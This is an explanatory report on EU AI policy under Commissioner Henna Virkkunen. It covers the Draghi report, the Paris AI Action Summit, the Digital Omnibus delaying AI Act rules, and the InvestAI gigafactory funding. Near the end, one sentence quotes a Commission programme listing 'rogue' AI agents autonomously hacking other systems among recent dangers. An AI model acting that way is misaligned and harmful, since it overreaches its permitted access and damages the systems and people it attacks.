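# Henna Virkkunen and the shift toward AI competitiveness at the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

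## The AI Act, the Draghi report and Virkkunen's position before Paris

Henna Virkkunen is a Finnish politician who has been the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy since December 2024. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, drafts EU laws and oversees how governments and companies follow them. Her portfolio covers artificial intelligence, semiconductors, cloud computing, telecoms and the rules for online platforms. She was previously a minister in Finland, whose posts included education and transport, and then a member of the European Parliament for ten years.

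Governments and technology companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Virkkunen promised industry there that she would cut red tape. The Commission announced an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI, and in the same week it dropped a proposed law on liability for AI harms. Many people see these events as Europe's shift from AI safety to investment and simplification, the Commission's word for reducing reporting duties and overlaps in EU law. Critics call much of this simplification deregulation. Whether the events marked a shift depends on Europe's position before the summit.

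### The AI Act and the earlier summits

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets duties according to the risk a system poses. It bans a few practices, including scoring citizens on their social behaviour and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Providers of high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or lending, must assess them and meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight before putting them on the market. The Act adds few or no duties for most other uses.

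The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must document how they trained a model and publish a summary of the training data, and they face heavier duties if the training used more than 10^25 computing operations. In February 2025, independent experts were still drafting a voluntary Code of Practice to explain how providers could meet these duties.

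The timetable, as it then stood, spread the law over three years:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with no duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; a duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending |
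| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

When the Paris summit opened, the AI Act's bans had applied for eight days and its main high-risk rules were almost eighteen months away. Companies' complaints about the Act were therefore mostly about costs they expected.

The Paris summit was the third in a series that was already moving away from its original subject, AI safety, before any European official spoke there. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risk of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. South Korea and Britain hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. They dropped "safety" from the title and put innovation and inclusivity on the agenda alongside it, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks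 for managing the risks of their most advanced models. France, with India as co-chair, named the third the AI Action Summit and organized it around public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance.

### What Draghi wrote about AI

In September 2023 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, to examine why Europe's economy was falling behind. The Commission published the Draghi report, *The future of European competitiveness*, a year later. Part A sets out the strategy, and Part B analyses individual sectors.

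Draghi's case on AI starts with investment. Investors put an estimated $8 billion of venture capital into AI in the EU in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the US and $15 billion in China, according to Part B of his report. American companies received 61% of the funding that went to the world's top AI start-ups, and EU companies received 6%. Since 2017, American developers had built 73% of foundation models (large models on which others build applications). Only 11% of EU companies used AI, against a target of 75% by 2030. The few European companies with their own generative models, such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had to look for capital overseas.

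The Draghi report attributes Europe's lag to problems with capital, skilled people and access to a large single market. It treats regulation mainly as part of the market problem, because rules differ between member states. Part A also dates the productivity gap with the US to the mid-1990s, when Europe missed the first internet boom, about two decades before the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and even longer before the AI Act.

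Part A does criticize regulation sharply. Draghi counts around 100 tech-focused laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. Both figures cover the whole digital sector, not just AI. He objects that many of these laws dictate business practices in advance to prevent harms that may never occur. His example is the AI Act, which adds requirements for general-purpose models above a threshold of computing power that some leading models had already passed. He argues that large companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, while young ones may decide to stay out of Europe.

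In Part B of his report, Draghi calls the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act "commendable" but criticizes their complexity and overlaps, and the risk that they contradict each other. He argues that companies unsure which rules apply could miss the early innovations in AI. Most of his evidence concerns the GDPR alone. Member states can set their own privacy rules in 15 areas, and Germany has 16 separate data protection authorities. One study he cites found that compliance costs led EU companies to cut their data storage by 26% relative to comparable American firms. He makes a strong case against uneven GDPR enforcement but a weaker one against the AI Act, because the AI chapter does not identify which provisions of the two laws conflict.

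Draghi's proposals focus mainly on building computing capacity and AI models. He wants a new "EU Cloud and AI Development Act" and more capacity for training AI on the EU's public supercomputers, three of which were then among the world's ten fastest. Public computing centres would give start-ups computing time in exchange for equity options, royalties or dividends, and would reinvest the proceeds in new machines. He also proposes an "AI Vertical Priorities Plan" for ten sectors, from cars and energy to pharmaceuticals and defence. Companies in each sector would pool their data to train specialised models, with EU funding and protection from antitrust action.

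In Part B, Draghi calls for simpler rules for small firms, the removal of overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act, and a fast review of the main AI-related laws at regular intervals, for example every three years. He also wants member states to harmonise their "sandboxes", supervised schemes in which companies can test new products with some regulatory flexibility. He accepts that Europe faces a trade-off between strong safeguards set in advance and lighter rules that favour investment. He asks for the lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards", but says little about what should happen when the two aims conflict.

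Draghi does not ask the EU to pause or repeal the AI Act in the report's chapters on AI and on simplification. The report's reputation on this point comes largely from what people said around it. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, quoted Draghi's spoken warning about the EU's privacy and AI laws that "we are killing our companies", which is much harsher than the text. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, summed up his message as saying that the EU's approach to tech regulation harms its companies more than it helps them, but Draghi does not put it as flatly in his own passages on AI. He did call for a pause of the high-risk rules later, in September 2025, as MLex's *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR* records.

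Draghi's diagnosis also has doubters. The European Parliament's *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (2025), a research note, reports the argument that Europe had very little technology regulation before 2010, while Google and Meta were getting started, and still produced no rival to them. Experts more often blame the lack of a digital single market and a unified capital market. Draghi would agree with much of this, since his analysis gives more space to fragmented markets and scarce capital than to the AI Act.

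### The hearing of 12 November 2024

Candidates for the Commission must answer questions from members of the European Parliament before taking office. Virkkunen's hearing lasted just over three hours. The transcript, *Confirmation hearing of Henna Virkkunen* (European Parliament, 2024), is the fullest record of her views before Paris.

She opened with the aim of making Europe an "AI continent", which she defined as the best place in the world to develop "trustworthy and advanced AI". She said she would launch the AI factories, EU-backed supercomputing sites for AI developers, in her first 100 days. Fifteen member states had put forward the first seven proposals the week before. She also planned an "Apply AI" strategy to increase the use of AI in industry and public services, an AI research council to attract scientists, and an EU Cloud and AI Development Act to expand computing capacity.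 She said she would implement the AI Act swiftly and called it "an enabler for innovation".

Red tape was already a main theme. Virkkunen said in her opening statement that she would strive to reduce reporting obligations, and that many digital laws were due for review during her term. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, told her that this was vague and asked how she would measure the promised cuts, and against what baseline. Virkkunen said that on her first day she would ask her staff to list every reporting duty in EU digital law, and would then see which could go. After a year she would return to Parliament with a "fitness check" of the digital rules. She gave no baseline. Hahn asked twice whether she would commit to scrapping two rules for each new one, and Virkkunen did not answer either time. Virkkunen also seemed unsure of the target. She told another member that the cut was to be 20%,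 and more than 30% for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), whereas Hahn had spoken of 25% to 35%.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, also raised the concern about overlapping rules, listing the GDPR and several newer laws and asking what Virkkunen would do about them. Virkkunen agreed that lawmakers had worked too much in isolation and should consolidate what they had passed. She saw the best chance to start in telecoms and cybersecurity, and did not mention the AI Act.

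When members asked about the AI Act directly, she defended it. She said that most uses of AI carry no risk and encouraged everyone to innovate there. Systems that decide who gets a job, a place in education or a bank loan should, she said, meet higher standards and pass an assessment before they reach the market, because they greatly affect people's lives. She mentioned known cases of discrimination by such systems. She told a Danish member who wanted public bodies to use more AI that they could do so without fear because the Act gave them a basis to build on. She also expected the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, to grow from 70 staff to 130 within a year.

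Her most considered answer was to Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative who cited Draghi to argue that regulation had damaged European competitiveness. Virkkunen took the criticism seriously and repeated her promise to cut bureaucracy. But she added that "regulation is often needed for the innovations", because a company that invests large sums in a new idea needs to know that the law will allow it. The same reasoning would also count against changing the rules frequently, a difficulty she did not address.

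She did not mention Draghi in that reply. She cited him three other times that evening, each time about investment and growth: on frontier technologies as a foundation of competitiveness, on venture capital for start-ups, and, in Finnish, on the single market and the technology gap with the US. Judging by the hearing, she accepted the Draghi report's economic diagnosis but did not take up its criticism of the AI Act.

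### The Competitiveness Compass

Von der Leyen announced on 27 November 2024 that the new Commission's first major initiative would build on the Draghi report. The Commission published this initiative, the Competitiveness Compass, on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. The Compass is a Communication, a planning document that, according to European Movement Ireland, is usually not legislation and binds nobody. It was meant to set priorities for the Commission's departments for five years.

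ERA Portal Austria's *A Competitiveness Compass for the EU* traces the Compass's three pillars to Draghi's strategy: closing the innovation gap, joining decarbonisation to competitiveness, and reducing dependencies. The Commission added five tasks that cut across all sectors, which its *Digital initiatives under the Competitiveness Compass* (2025) lists as simplification, the single market, financing, skills and coordination. In the Compass, which was published before the Paris summit, the Commission also promised "Apply AI" and AI gigafactories, much larger versions of the AI factories, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *A Competitiveness Compass for the EU* (2025).

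Simplification was by now a headline aim. An agency report in the Lokmat Times gives the target as a cut in administrative burdens of at least 25% for all firms and at least 35% for SMEs. Draghi had asked for more in Part A of his report, urging the Commission to carry out in full the 25% cut in reporting duties it had already announced and to go as far as 50% for SMEs. He also wanted each Commission to spend at least the first six months of its term testing existing laws before proposing new ones. The Commission instead scheduled its first "omnibus" package, a bundle of amendments to several laws, for late February 2025, less than three months after taking office.

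### How far the report set the agenda

The European Commission's page on *The future of European competitiveness* describes many of Draghi's recommendations as reflected in von der Leyen's political guidelines and in her mission letters to each commissioner. But she published the guidelines in July 2024, and the report came out in September. *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness*, by the law firm HSF Kramer, cites her explanation at the launch press conference that Draghi's work had informed the guidelines before the report was published. This is quite possible, since he had been working on the report for most of a year, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

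The opposite reading is that the report lent Draghi's prestige to an agenda the Commission had already planned. His text gives this some support, since it refers to the AI factories as part of an existing Commission package and to the 25% cut in reporting duties as "already announced". On these two points, which are close to what the Commission would present in Paris, he was endorsing Commission policy and asking for more of it. Virkkunen gave a similar account at her hearing. When a member asked how she would depart from von der Leyen's guidelines, she answered, again without mentioning Draghi, that the programme rested on them because Parliament had backed them in July.

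Still, the German technology site heise online, in *Draghi competition report*, expected von der Leyen to dislike much of the report and called its pages on key technologies a merciless reckoning with past failures. The EU Cloud and AI Development Act is the clearest sign of borrowing from Draghi, who proposed it in September, two months before Virkkunen promised it under the same name. But the Commission supplied much of the report's data, and its officials may have had the idea first. According to Chambers' *EU Competitiveness Compass*, a lawyers' briefing, the Compass also draws on the work of Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, who had reported on the single market earlier in 2024.

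Bertuzzi (2024), reporting for MLex on the day of publication, overstated Draghi's role by describing him as the statesman whose task was to draw up the next Commission's political programme. Parliament had already voted on one. The report seems to have mattered most for the order of priorities. It gave the Commission a diagnosis it could cite for putting competitiveness first, and the Compass adopted its three-part plan. It had less influence on the AI measures themselves, and it is hard to find any influence on the AI Act before Paris. Draghi had asked for the overlaps to be removed, but by February 2025 the Commission had not proposed any change to the law.

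## Virkkunen's pledge to cut red tape and what became of it

### What she did and said in Paris

Virkkunen's official programme in Paris had little to do with red tape. On Monday 10 February she was due to join a panel on AI governance and report on the Code of Practice, according to *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* (2025), a European Commission preview published that day. More than 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society were helping to shape the Code. The Code would explain the transparency and copyright duties for every general-purpose AI model on the European market, and how providers of the most advanced models should assess and reduce risks. The Commission stressed that it would add no duties to those already in the AI Act.

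She was also to take part in a workshop on AI factories that day. The EU had chosen the first seven in December and expected them to at least triple its computing capacity for AI. On Tuesday she was to visit Station F, a large start-up incubator in Paris, and give a speech on Europe's strengths in trustworthy AI, including its researchers and supercomputers. The preview listed no event on simplification.

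Virkkunen's best-known remarks from the summit came in a Reuters interview carried by the Gulf Times. She agreed with industry that Europe had "too much overlapping regulation" and said, "We will cut red tape and the administrative burden from our industries." Bortoletto (2025) reported in *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence*, for the news site Eunews, that she also promised to apply the AI Act in a very innovation-friendly way. He expected the Commission to do this through its omnibus packages, one due in late February and two more in the second half of the year.

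French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar promise more bluntly on Monday evening. "We will simplify," he told the summit, adding that Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world". He said France would take the same approach to data centres, market authorisation and AI as it had to Notre-Dame, the Paris cathedral it rebuilt quickly after a fire under simpler rules passed for the project. The comparison suits data centres best, since they are also building projects that have to wait for permits. It fits the AI Act less well because most of the Act's duties concern how a company tests and documents its product.

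In these remarks Virkkunen did not say which laws overlapped, which duties companies would no longer have, or whether the Commission would reopen the AI Act itself. Applying a law in a friendly way usually means leaving its text alone and helping companies with guidance, whereas an omnibus package changes the text. Brian Chen, policy director of the American nonprofit Data & Society, already feared such a change, telling Reuters at the summit that pressure from the US and elsewhere could weaken the Act's protections.

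### From overlaps to "targeted amendments"

In March 2025 Virkkunen was still talking about digital rules in general. She told a conference in Brussels that most of the rules from the past ten to fifteen years overlapped, and that the same small and medium-sized companies often had to comply with several of them (Kroet, *EU Commissioner touts April launch of AI plan to boost deployment*, Euronews). Her remedy was the "fitness check" of digital law that she had promised at her hearing in November 2024.

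The idea of delaying the AI Act became public in June. Poland, which then chaired the meetings of EU ministers, proposed a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to pause or postpone parts of the Act. Its secretary of state for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, promoted it to other ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June. Agence Europe reported Virkkunen's response under the headline *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*.

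In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, wrote to von der Leyen asking for a two-year pause before the main duties began, so that they could prepare and the Commission could simplify the rules further. In a separate letter that month, more than 50 organisations, including the digital-rights group Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC, warned against delaying or reopening the Act. They argued that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work.

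Draghi joined the debate in September, at a conference on the first anniversary of his report. According to Kroet and Genovese's *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, he said that the bans had taken effect "without major complications" and that the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified companies' responsibilities. He objected only to the next stage, which covers high-risk systems in areas such as health and critical infrastructure, and wanted to pause it "until we better understand the drawbacks". This was more than he had asked for in his report. It is also a slightly odd condition for ending the pause, because many of a rule's drawbacks become visible only once companies have to follow it.

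Virkkunen did not take up his call at first. A week later, on 23 September, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that she wanted to keep the original timetable, provided the technical standards were ready in time. She had earlier warned that a delay could itself undermine legal certainty.

The condition about standards turned out to matter most. The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as that a system must be accurate and that people must be able to oversee it. European standards bodies turn these into technical specifications called harmonised standards. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, it has to work out for itself what would satisfy a regulator.

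The standards were still not ready in November. At the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, Virkkunen announced that "targeted amendments" to the AI Act would come the following week. Kroet, in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*, quotes her as saying that the standards "need to be ready one year before the next phase", which was due in August 2026. By that measure they were already late in September, when she was still defending the timetable. She now cited legal certainty as a reason to change the law, though she had earlier cited it as a reason not to delay. She would not say whether the amendments would include a formal pause, but said the Commission remained "very committed to the main principles".

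It is hard to tell how much the standards drove the decision and how much political pressure did. US President Donald Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose laws targeted American technology companies, and the Commission repeatedly denied giving in to anyone. But there was a real practical problem, because in September most member states had still not made clear which authority would enforce the Act. Many companies would have faced the high-risk rules without a standard to follow or a regulator to ask.

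### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted amendments in March 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, committed in May to approving the agreed text (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Parliament gave final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), six days before the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring would have started.

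The new dates are the best-known part:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

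In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council justify the delay by citing late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. They argue that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs without good reason. The companies had asked for a two-year delay and got sixteen months for most high-risk uses and twelve for AI inside products.

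The delay covered only part of the AI Act. The bans and the duties for general-purpose AI models stayed in force, and the remaining rules were still due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review warned organisations against treating the new law as a broad pause.

Lawmakers also made compliance easier for smaller firms. SMEs can describe a high-risk system on a simplified form. The Commission must design the form, and outside assessors must accept it. All SMEs, rather than only the very smallest companies, can now use a lighter version of the quality management system, the internal procedures for keeping a product compliant. Many of the concessions also extend to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the SME category. For most breaches, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps the limit is now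 whichever is lower, as it already was for SMEs. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €3 million, down from €15 million.

A change to the training rule slightly eased the requirements for every company that provides or uses AI. These companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

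In Paris, Virkkunen had complained mainly about overlapping rules, and efforts to reduce them have had mixed results. The biggest change was for machinery. AI in machines, such as the emergency brake of a forklift truck, would have come under both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. Lawmakers took machinery out of most of the AI Act and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it can limit because another law already gives equal protection. Most of the relief therefore depends on decisions the Commission has yet to make.

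Some of the other changes are slight. Under one new clause, a system that meets the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but the cybersecurity law already provided for this. Another change addresses overlaps with the GDPR, which Draghi had criticised. An organisation that must assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights can now refer to its existing data protection assessment or reuse parts of it.

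Lawmakers tightened the rules in two places. First, they banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers apps built for this purpose, and also general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice. Second, lawmakers put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with powers to inspect and fine. A big provider now deals mainly with one supervisor for these systems, which is simpler for the company and perhaps also makes supervision harder to evade.

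### One example: a hiring tool

A company with 40 employees might sell software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system.

Under the original timetable, the company would have had to meet the full set of duties from 2 August 2026. It would have had to manage risks throughout the product's life, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation and have a quality management system. The software would have had to keep logs, allow a person to oversee it, and be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Before selling the product, the company would have had to confirm that it met these requirements, a check that providers of hiring tools can do themselves, and enter it in an EU database. After that, the company would have had to monitor how the tool performed and report serious incidents.

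These duties remain in law almost unchanged, but they now begin on 2 December 2027. The company can use the simplified documentation form and the lighter quality management system. Until then, data protection and discrimination law continue to apply.

For a particular product, the delay can last much longer than sixteen months. The AI Act has always exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules began, unless the provider later makes significant changes to their design. Lawmakers kept this exemption and moved its cut-off to the new date. If the company launched its tool in October 2026, the old dates would have required it to comply before its first sale. Now it can sell the same version to new customers in 2028 or 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. A tool intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no final date for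 one intended for private employers.

How much the exemption matters depends on how often companies redesign their software. A tool that changes substantially every year will soon come under the rules. But the exemption gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid major changes afterwards, even ones that would make the tool fairer.

### Too little or too much

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the new law does too little. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only bought itself time. In her view, the AI Act overregulates, particularly through overly demanding requirements for high-risk systems. A later deadline doesn't change those requirements. The hiring example largely supports her view, since the company ends up with nearly the same duties. Her criticism applies less well to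 machinery, where lawmakers changed which law applies.

Business groups had supported the Digital Omnibus on AI but wanted more. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, met Virkkunen in February 2026 with the message that reducing the regulatory burden must remain a priority, according to its *The Digital Rulebook at a turning point* (2026). By July, industry was complaining that simplification was too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far, according to Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026). *Tracking progress in the EU's simplification effort*, a February 2026 paper from the European Policy Centre, a think tank, also found limited progress in practice, but it covers the whole simplification programme, and most of the measures were still under negotiation when it appeared.

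Trade unions have made the most specific case that people lost protection. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake when someone steps in front of it. The AI fails to recognise a worker, the forklift does not brake, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the software was at fault. The AI Act would require testing and logs for such a system, but the Machinery Regulation as it stands has no equivalent rules for AI. Ståhl and Romani add that the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, so lawmakers did not need to remove machinery from it. They attribute the removal to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

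Ståhl and Romani's account of a two-year gap needs some qualification. The high-risk rules for machinery had not started to apply, and would not have done so before August 2027. If the Commission meets its deadline, workers will get the new safeguards a year later than originally planned, at the same time as the rules for medical devices and other products. The forklift's brake would also still count as a safety component under the amended definition, because its failure would endanger people. Ståhl and Romani are more convincing about the content of the new rules. The Commission has to ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, but nobody yet knows how it will translate each requirement. In the meantime manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, although, as Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard can only explain how to meet a legal duty, not create one.

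Michael O'Flaherty, human rights commissioner at the Council of Europe, the continent's main human-rights organisation, had raised a broader objection before the Commission published its proposal. He told Euronews at the Web Summit that he had no problem with joining up rules more efficiently, but warned against discarding the laws' "core protective elements" under pressure from technology companies.

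Lawmakers state in the preamble that they wanted to ease compliance without reducing the level of protection. That claim is defensible for the simplified forms and shared assessments, which mostly save paperwork, but much harder to defend for the delay. Someone rejected by an untested hiring tool in 2027 has fewer safeguards than the original Act would have provided, and because older systems are exempt, some people will still lack those safeguards well after the new date. The missing standards are a good reason to postpone the rules, but they do not explain why a product launched during the postponement should stay exempt afterwards.

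### Her latest progress report

Virkkunen reports to Parliament and the Council every year on simplification and enforcement. Her second report covers August 2025 to July 2026, and the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement* summarised it on 4 November 2026. She counts the digital simplification package among her main achievements. It includes the Digital Omnibus on AI, a second omnibus proposal and a plan for digital "business wallets" to simplify dealings with public administrations. She also cites a new help desk for companies and authorities with questions about the AI Act, and enforcement action against online platforms under other laws. She intends to continue with a "regulatory deep cleaning" of Europe's digital legislation.

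BusinessEurope described the promised fitness check as still under way in February 2026, almost fifteen months after she took office. The European Commission has since estimated, in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), that its 12 omnibus packages and other simplification measures could save €22.3 billion a year in administrative costs across the economy once they are fully in place. It gives no separate figure for AI. Many of the measures still need approval from Parliament and the Council, and the Commission urges both to agree quickly. The programme also lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the dangers Europe has recently faced, alongside Russian attacks and wildfires.

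## InvestAI, the €200 billion announcement

The Commission brought a spending plan to Paris as well as the promise of simpler rules. On 11 February 2025 von der Leyen launched InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe, including a new €20 billion fund for four AI gigafactories. Each would have around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as each of the AI factories the EU was then setting up. Researchers and companies of any size would use the gigafactories to train very large models in fields such as medicine and science, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). Von der Leyen compared the plan to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together.

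Virkkunen called it "a historical day" and said that the EU had "set the foundation for our future AI gigafactories". Her published statement covered only the gigafactories, which made up a tenth of the €200 billion. The Commission had already promised them in the Competitiveness Compass, so the news in Paris was the size of the gigafactory fund and the €200 billion total.

### The parts of the €200 billion

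Von der Leyen told the summit that the EU would contribute €50 billion of the €200 billion and that "providers, investors and industry" had pledged the rest. The other €150 billion came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, which more than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral, had announced the day before. International investors had "earmarked" this money for AI opportunities in Europe over five years, according to Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025), an AFP report.

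Private money made up 75% of the total and EU money the other 25%. If the whole gigafactory fund counts towards the EU's €50 billion, it takes up 40% of that amount. Split across four sites, the fund averages €5 billion per site, or about €50,000 per chip, including the building, power supply and network.

Earmarking is a fairly weak commitment. An investor who earmarks money for European AI still has to find companies worth backing and can decide against all of them. Some of the €150 billion would probably have gone to European companies without the summit, and it seems hard to separate that part from the rest.

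### How the financing was meant to work

The Commission uses "mobilise" to mean bringing about investment from any source. It puts in a limited sum, expects this to attract a larger private one, and announces the two together. In the InvestAI announcement, for instance, it said that €10 billion of public support for AI factories would unlock more than ten times as much private investment. InvestAI itself partly reversed this order. Investors pledged three quarters of the total on Monday, and on Tuesday von der Leyen said that EU money would "top up" what they had promised. The EU can hardly claim to have attracted the investors' pledge with money it had not yet offered.

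For the gigafactories, the Commission planned a "layered fund", in which investors choose between shares with different levels of risk and return. The EU budget would reduce the risk for the other investors, which in such a fund usually means taking the first losses.

Suppose the EU puts €1 billion into the bottom layer of a €5 billion fund and private investors put €4 billion into the layer above. If the fund loses €600 million, the EU bears all of it. If it loses €1.5 billion, the EU loses its whole €1 billion and the private investors lose €500 million, or 12.5% of their money. Without layers, they would have lost 30%. This protection can persuade cautious investors to join, but it means taxpayers lose most when a project fails.

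The Commission said the EU's first contribution would come from existing programmes with a digital component: Digital Europe, the research programme Horizon Europe and the investment programme InvestEU. Member states could add money from their cohesion funds, which the EU gives them mainly for poorer regions. Spending money from these budgets on gigafactories leaves less for the other projects they fund.

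### France's €109 billion and the US Stargate plan

Two other large figures were in the news that week. Kroet (2025), in *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment*, set out all three:

| Plan | Announced total | Period | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €200 billion | Five years for the private part | EU, €50 billion; private investors, €150 billion |
| France | €109 billion | "The coming years" | Investment in AI projects in France |
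| Stargate (US) | $500 billion, about €480 billion | Four years, with $100 billion at once | A joint venture including OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank |

Macron called the French plan "the equivalent for France" of Stargate. That is about right per person, since France has roughly a fifth as many people as the US and the plan's total was a little over a fifth of Stargate's. InvestAI was much smaller per person. The EU has about 450 million people, around 100 million more than the US, but InvestAI's total was less than half of Stargate's.

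Such comparisons are rough, however. Stargate's backers planned to build AI infrastructure, whereas most of InvestAI's total was for AI opportunities of any kind, which could include shares in a software start-up. The French and European figures may also overlap, because an international investor could count spending on a data centre near Paris towards both. All three figures were statements of intent. Stargate's partners, for example, said they would spend $100 billion immediately and "up to" $500 billion in total.

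### From 76 proposals to a formal call

The Commission first invited non-binding expressions of interest in building gigafactories. By the deadline of 20 June 2025 it had received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, according to its *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). Virkkunen put the companies' combined investment plans at over €230 billion but warned that some of the projects might never be built, according to Newswav's *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says*.

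The Commission's spokesperson was less careful a few days later, in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). When journalists asked whether the Commission would pause the AI Act, he said it would not. He then cited the 76 "applications" as proof of rapid progress on the promises made in Paris. The companies could not yet apply, because the EU had no legal basis for funding gigafactories and had not opened a call.

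On 16 January 2026, the Council adopted Regulation 2026/150, which provided the legal basis by extending the mandate of EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, to gigafactories. The formal call had slipped several times by then. In Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*, it was expected by the end of 2025, while EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* gave "February 2026 or later". The call opened on 30 July 2026, almost eighteen months after the summit.

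The smaller AI factories made faster progress. Their number had grown from seven to 19 by July 2026, including six that EuroHPC JU (2025) announced in October 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). But the EU had been planning the factories since January 2024, and they build on its existing supercomputers.

### What the EU is now offering

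The call is for up to seven gigafactories, in two groups or "lots". EuroHPC JU measures their size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. On this scale JUPITER, the German supercomputer behind the most powerful AI factory, has about 24,000, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). The sums per site come from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), a page on an EU website:

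| | Lot 1: up to four sites | Lot 2: up to three larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size when complete | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| EU money for all sites | Up to €2 billion | Up to €3 billion |

Member states must at least match the EU's €5 billion, which brings public money to about €10 billion. The Commission expects another €20 billion from private companies. Funding would average about €4.3 billion per site across seven sites, slightly less than the €5 billion per site in the Paris plan and within the Commission's estimate of what a gigafactory costs.

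The sites have also become smaller. In Paris, the Commission spoke of around 100,000 latest-generation chips at each one. A newer chip has the computing power of several H100s, so a consortium can now meet the minimum with far fewer than 100,000 chips. In the first phase, a Lot 1 site needs only as much capacity as today's leading AI factory, so it could open at roughly the size of JUPITER and become a gigafactory only later.

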